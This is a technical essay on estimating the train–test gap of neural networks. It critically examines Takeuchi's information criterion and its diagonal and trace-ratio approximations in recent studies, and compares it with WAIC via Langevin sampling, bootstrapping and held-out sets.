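In 1994 Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari rederived TIC for neural networks and called it the network information criterion. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues tested it on deep networks in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2020), and said they knew of no earlier test. To compute the matrices exactly, they shrank the images from three standard collections to 7 by 7 greyscale pixels. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, on 5,000 to 50,000 images.

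Thomas and colleagues estimated the gap between training and test loss as $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)/n$, leaving out the directions in which the Hessian's eigenvalues were very small. This estimate tracked the actual gap closely, and much better than the trace of the Hessian alone. But they calculated both matrices on test data, so the experiment supports the formula without showing that it can replace a test set.

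They also tried two shortcuts. One replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix $F$, which is the average outer product of the gradients when the labels come from the network's own predicted probabilities. This made almost no difference. The other is the trace ratio $\mathrm{tr}(J)/\mathrm{tr}(F)$, which requires no matrix inversion. It worked best when the gap was large and tended to overestimate small gaps.

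### Approximating the matrices for larger networks

In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) applied these shortcuts to much larger networks. They trained more than 5,000 models with 12 architectures on four image data sets. The largest network, VGG-16, has about 134 million parameters.

Exact calculation is infeasible at this scale. Even for ResNet-8, a small image classifier with about 4.9 million parameters, storing the two matrices would take about 200 terabytes of memory.

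The versions that need less computation keep only part of each matrix. The block-diagonal approximation ignores the entries that link different layers. The diagonal approximation ignores every off-diagonal entry, so inverting the matrix only means dividing by each diagonal entry, with damping to prevent division by zero. The trace ratio uses only the sums of the two matrices' diagonals.

A correct model, where $J=H$, shows what these approximations can lose. Suppose it has either ten parameters with separate effects or ten parameters that matter only through their sum:

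| Estimated number of effective parameters | Ten separate parameters | Ten parameters that act only through their sum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trace, with a pseudo-inverse | 10 | 1 |
| Diagonal approximation | 10 | 10 |
| Trace ratio | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal approximation counts redundant parameters as if each could fit its own share of the noise, while the trace ratio doesn't count parameters at all. Naganuma and colleagues correctly describe the trace ratio as a lower bound on the diagonal approximation, but it can be too low by a factor as large as the number of parameters.

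They also state that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are exactly equal for classifiers with piecewise linear activations, but this holds only for entries within a layer. If a network's output is $w_2w_1x$, the second derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $x$, which contributes to the Hessian of the loss but not to the Fisher matrix. The diagonals do agree, and the two approximations that require the least computation use only the diagonals.

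The diagonal approximation was six to seven times as fast as exact calculation on four of the five small networks and 28 times as fast on the widest. The trace ratio was faster still on the widest network, where it cut the time from 105 seconds to 1.9. Only that result matches the 50-fold speedup reported for the diagonal approximation. For VGG-16, where exact calculation is impossible, the diagonal approximation took 13 seconds and the trace ratio 11, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle.

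### Good correlations, but for what reason?

Naganuma and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate within each combination of architecture and data set, then correlated the trace ratio with the absolute difference between training and test loss. The results include these:

| Network and data | Parameters per training image | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, shrunken digits | 0.09 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
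| Three layers, shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| Six layers, full-size digits | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The correlation was high for every network with more parameters than images, though the relationship was far from linear for the six-layer network. Results were mixed for the small networks. The exact trace did better than the trace ratio for the two-layer network, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but its correlation for the three-layer network had the wrong sign (−0.62).

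The authors attribute the pattern to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves during training almost like a model linear in its parameters:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla f(x,\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradients of the output hardly change during training, so the tangent kernel $K$, the matrix of inner products between the gradients for different examples, hardly changes either. According to the paper, this gives the training loss a single minimum and restores the conditions that TIC needs.

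The Hessian still has no inverse. The paper argues that the Hessian is positive definite because the Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel have the same eigenvalues, and the kernel's are all positive. But the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. With 40,000 images and ten classes, the Fisher matrix of ResNet-8 on the training data has at most 360,000 nonzero eigenvalues, which leaves at least 4.5 million directions with zero curvature.

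The authors also didn't measure how close their networks were to the regime. They used the ratio of parameters to images as a proxy, and they acknowledge that a high ratio isn't sufficient. One of their experiments points to another explanation. When they trained a three-layer linear network on 5 per cent of the shrunken digits instead of all of them, the rank correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.81, even though the network was no wider and still had only 0.36 parameters per image. Less data means a larger gap, which may simply be easier to detect.

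If a network really is in the tangent kernel regime, squared error has a simpler correction. After training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the fitted values are

$$\hat y=(I-e^{-\eta Kt})\,y+e^{-\eta Kt}f_0,$$

where $f_0$ contains the predictions before training. The fit is linear in the responses, so the covariance penalty applies directly. Its degrees of freedom are the sum of $1-e^{-\eta\kappa_jt}$ over the eigenvalues $\kappa_j$ of the kernel. The calculation needs no Hessian, and it handles early stopping. With enough training every term approaches 1, and the optimism at the same inputs approaches $2\sigma^2$, as it should when the network fits every response. The approximation may not describe ordinary networks, however. Luo and Zhu compared the optimism of three-layer networks with that of kernel models and found that the two behaved differently.

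### The validation data do much of the work

Naganuma and colleagues calculated the correction on validation data, which the network had not seen in training. This matters more than any of the approximations. In linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, an example with inputs $x$ and prediction error $r$ has gradient $-rx$ and Hessian $xx^\top$. The trace ratio is then

$$\frac{\sum_ir_i^2\,\|x_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2},$$

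which is a weighted average of the squared errors. On validation data, it is a weighted validation error. When the training error is close to zero, the gap nearly equals the validation error, so the trace ratio would correlate with the gap even if the theory behind TIC were wrong.

For a classifier, the ratio compares the actual errors of the predicted probabilities with the errors those probabilities imply. Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 for every image. It is right about every training image and wrong about one validation image in ten. If all the output gradients have the same length, the trace ratio is 0.01 on the training data and 9.9 on the validation data. The validation ratio mostly reflects the network's overconfidence about new images.

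The full trace also depends on which data are used to compute it. In the earlier regression with 50 parameters and 100 observations, the optimism of the squared error at new inputs is 1.52. The formula gives 0.50 on average if its matrices come from the training data and about 2.1 if they come from a large held-out set. With such a held-out set, subtracting the training error from the held-out error would give the correct optimism without the formula.

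Correlations don't depend on scale, and the formulas in the paper make the size of the gap harder to recover. The main text equates the gap per example with $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)$, but the appendix correctly sets the trace equal to $n$ times the gap. Within one architecture and data set this doesn't affect the correlations, because $n$ is constant. But adding the undivided trace to the average loss of a network trained on 40,000 images makes the correction 40,000 times too large. The trace ratio is instead too small, because it leaves out the number of directions in which the network can fit noise.

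AIC's parameter count does not help here either. For ResNet-8 it would give a correction of 123 per image, but a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3.

### How far do the results extend?

In these experiments, Naganuma and colleagues trained the networks without batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network using each batch's statistics) or data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of the examples), because both can move training away from the tangent kernel regime. Many image classifiers use both, so the correlations may not hold for them.

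The authors suggest that TIC should also suit large language models, because these have many more parameters than data. They cite Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), but the main model in that paper, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its ratio of 0.05 parameters per token is similar to those of the small networks for which the correlations were often negative.

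Their practical test used successive halving, a method that starts training with many settings and repeatedly drops the ones that look worst. For ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, successive halving kept the best setting when it used TIC and the third best when it used validation loss. This was a single experiment, so the difference could be luck, and the best and third-best settings may perform almost equally well.

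The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer TIC, but it compares the noise of one method with the bias of another. It gives the bias of a held-out estimate as order $1/\sqrt n$ and that of leave-one-out cross-validation, to which TIC is equivalent in large samples, as order $1/n$. However, $1/\sqrt n$ is the usual order of the held-out estimate's standard deviation, and the estimate is unbiased for the model fitted to the remaining data. Leave-one-out also has sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt n$.

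Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), including Naganuma, got much weaker results in a larger benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared about 40 measures that might predict the gap. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. TIC's correction averaged 0.08, so it ordered about 54 per cent of pairs correctly. For one architecture it scored −0.35. On the same scale, Naganuma and colleagues' result for ResNet-8 was 0.77, or 88 per cent of pairs ordered correctly.

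How well TIC tracked the gap depended on what varied between the models. Their average correlation was 0.32 when only the learning rate changed, but −0.23 when only the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) changed. An analyst who used TIC to choose the weight decay would therefore tend to pick the wrong setting.

The two studies use different architectures, and Nakai and colleagues measure gaps in accuracy, whereas TIC estimates a gap in log-likelihood. A network can become much too confident, which raises its test loss, without misclassifying more images. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement this explains. Several measures of sharpness, or how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, predicted the gap better than TIC did, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.36.

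### Sampling instead of inverting

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe introduced, avoids the inverse Hessian. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where the result of fitting is a distribution over parameters, called the posterior, that favours those with a high likelihood. The criterion estimates the optimism of the total log-likelihood by the functional variance:

$$V=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\ell(x_i,\theta)\big].$$

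The variance is taken over posterior draws of the parameters, with the data fixed. If an example's log-likelihood varies a lot between draws, the data don't determine the fit well at that point, and the fit can follow the noise there more closely.

In a large sample from a regular model, the posterior is roughly normal around $\hat\theta$ with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. A small move $\delta$ in the parameters changes the log-likelihood of example $i$ by about $s_i^\top\delta$, where $s_i$ is its score. The variance of this change is $s_i^\top H^{-1}s_i/n$, and summing over the examples gives $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)$, the TIC penalty.

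We can check this on the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, using a normal model with an unknown mean, a known variance of 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The posterior of the mean is normal with variance 1/4. The functional variance is 12.625, and TIC's correction is 12.5. The small difference comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood.

When the parameters are numerous, the two corrections separate. The table applies both to least squares with 100 observations and noise variance 1, assuming that every observation has the same influence on its own fitted value. The functional variance uses the known noise variance and a flat prior:

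| Optimism in squared error, same inputs | 10 parameters | 50 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| TIC, from the training residuals | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Functional variance | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With 100 parameters, the model fits every response exactly, so the training gradients and TIC's correction are both zero. The functional variance still accounts for half of the optimism, because the posterior draws scatter around the exact fit.

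Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, prove that the functional variance is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the generalization gap for ridge regression with more coefficients than observations. The error shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$, however many coefficients there are, and the noise need not be normal. But they assume that the total variance of the inputs is bounded and the penalty is fixed, which bounds the effective number of parameters. The theorem therefore covers a large model with a modest number of effective parameters, but not a network that memorises its data.

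Drawing from the posterior of a network requires an approximation. Okuno and Yano use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac\delta2\nabla U(\theta_t)+\sqrt\delta\,e_t.$$

Here $U$ is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, $\delta$ is a small step size and $e_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. The analyst starts from the trained network, records the log-likelihood of every training example at each step, computes the variance across steps for each example, and adds up these variances. The method uses only gradients, so ordinary training code can run it with small changes.

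In one ridge regression experiment with 800 observations and 1,200 coefficients, the true gap was 4.46. The Langevin estimate averaged 4.34, while TIC gave 788, or 278 without the smallest eigenvalues. The comparison puts TIC at a disadvantage because it uses the version that ignores the ridge penalty. Shibata's criterion for penalised likelihood behaved much like the functional variance, but computing it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every coefficient.

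The next test used simulated data for networks with one hidden layer and up to 2,550 parameters. The Langevin estimates were between 73 and 106 per cent of the true gap with 1,000 observations, and between 31 and 65 per cent with 50. The correction is useful in the larger samples but leaves much of the optimism uncorrected in the smaller ones.

On seven real data sets with 208 to 949 cases, the corrected training loss had a rank correlation of 0.75 with tenfold cross-validation, compared with −0.75 for the uncorrected loss. Seven data sets are too few to establish much, but the reversal of sign is encouraging. The corrected loss exceeded the cross-validated loss on six of the seven, by up to 34 per cent.

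The method takes a lot of computation for a large network. The Langevin runs on real data took 10,000 steps, each requiring a full pass through the data to compute the gradient, whereas Naganuma and colleagues trained VGG-16 with 250 passes. Estimating each gradient from a small batch would reduce the computation but add noise that the equation doesn't account for. The analyst must also supply the noise variance, and an estimate from the residuals of an overfitted network will be too small.

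In Nakai and colleagues' benchmark, WAIC's correction did no better than TIC's. Its average rank correlation with the gap on ordinary test images was −0.10, and for one architecture it was −0.45.

The Laplace approximation reduces computation by replacing the posterior with a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse Hessian. Some versions treat only the last layer or a subset of the parameters as uncertain, so a functional variance computed from them would miss the optimism that the remaining parameters contribute. The local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures the complexity of a network whose Hessian has no inverse. It describes how the likelihood averaged over the prior changes with the sample size, which is different from the gap between training and test performance.

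### Bootstrapping a network

In principle, the bootstrap can estimate a neural network's optimism as it does any other model's. Luo and Zhu point out that simulation can measure the optimism of almost any predictive model, including neural networks, because it requires only the model's predictions. But the network must be retrained on each draw, so 200 draws for VGG-16, at 250 passes each, would take 50,000 passes through a data set of the original size.

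Randomness in training also adds to the variance between draws, so a precise average requires more draws. If the estimated gap in the error rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between draws, averaging ten draws gives a standard error of 0.16 points and averaging a hundred gives 0.05. Fixing the random seed removes only some of the training randomness, because a new sample still changes the batches.

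More runs don't remove the overlap bias. If a network memorises its data and has an error rate of 10 per cent on undrawn images, its corrected error is only 3.7 per cent. Scoring the refits on only the undrawn images avoids this bias, but each draw then amounts to holding out 37 per cent of the data.

Starting each refit from the trained network can save time, but that network has already learned from the examples that the bootstrap sample leaves out, and a short refit may not remove their influence. In the earlier regression with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, trained this time to its minimum, 100 more steps on a bootstrap sample move the slow coefficient only 39 per cent of the way to its new value. To first order, the bootstrap estimate is then 1.39 effective parameters instead of 2.

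A warm start fails under squared error when the network fits every response exactly. Every example then has zero loss and zero gradient, so the trained weights are already at a minimum for any bootstrap sample. Refitting leaves the weights unchanged, and the estimated optimism is zero.

Okuno and Yano's cross-validation used warm starts of this kind. They trained each network on the full data set and then continued training on nine tenths of it, at a lower learning rate. The cross-validated losses may therefore be too low, which could explain part of the difference from the Langevin estimates. They also left out some refits that were unstable. They report that the networks from different folds ended up in different local minima, so even a warm start doesn't guarantee comparable refits.

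### The price of a held-out set

Testing a network on a held-out set requires one training run and one pass through the held-out examples. It works for any measure of performance, and the network doesn't have to be smooth, correctly specified or at a minimum of the training loss. With 10,000 held-out images and an error rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. If only one of two networks is right on 4 per cent of the images, and both are right or both wrong on the rest, the standard error of the difference in their error rates is at most 0.2 points.

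The main drawback of holding out data is that the network learns from less of it. If the error rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, holding out a tenth of the data raises an error rate of 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. The analyst can then train a final network on all the data, which requires a second run, and treat the held-out result as slightly pessimistic. If the analyst also used the held-out set for tuning, a fair final estimate requires another set that was not used for training or tuning.

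Holding data out gives an imprecise estimate of prediction error when there are few cases. The smallest of Okuno and Yano's data sets has 208 cases, so holding out a tenth leaves 21 for testing. If the prediction errors are normal, the mean squared error on 21 cases has a standard deviation of 31 per cent of its value. On all 208 cases it would be about 10 per cent, so a correction to the training error, which uses all the cases, is attractive here even if it is only roughly right.

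A rare outcome also makes estimates from held-out data noisy in a larger data set. Takano and colleagues' records of heart attack patients include 135 deaths, so a random fifth of the patients would include about 27. If a model identifies half of those deaths, the standard error of that proportion is almost 10 percentage points. Repeating the split and averaging the results would reduce the noise, but each new split requires another training run.
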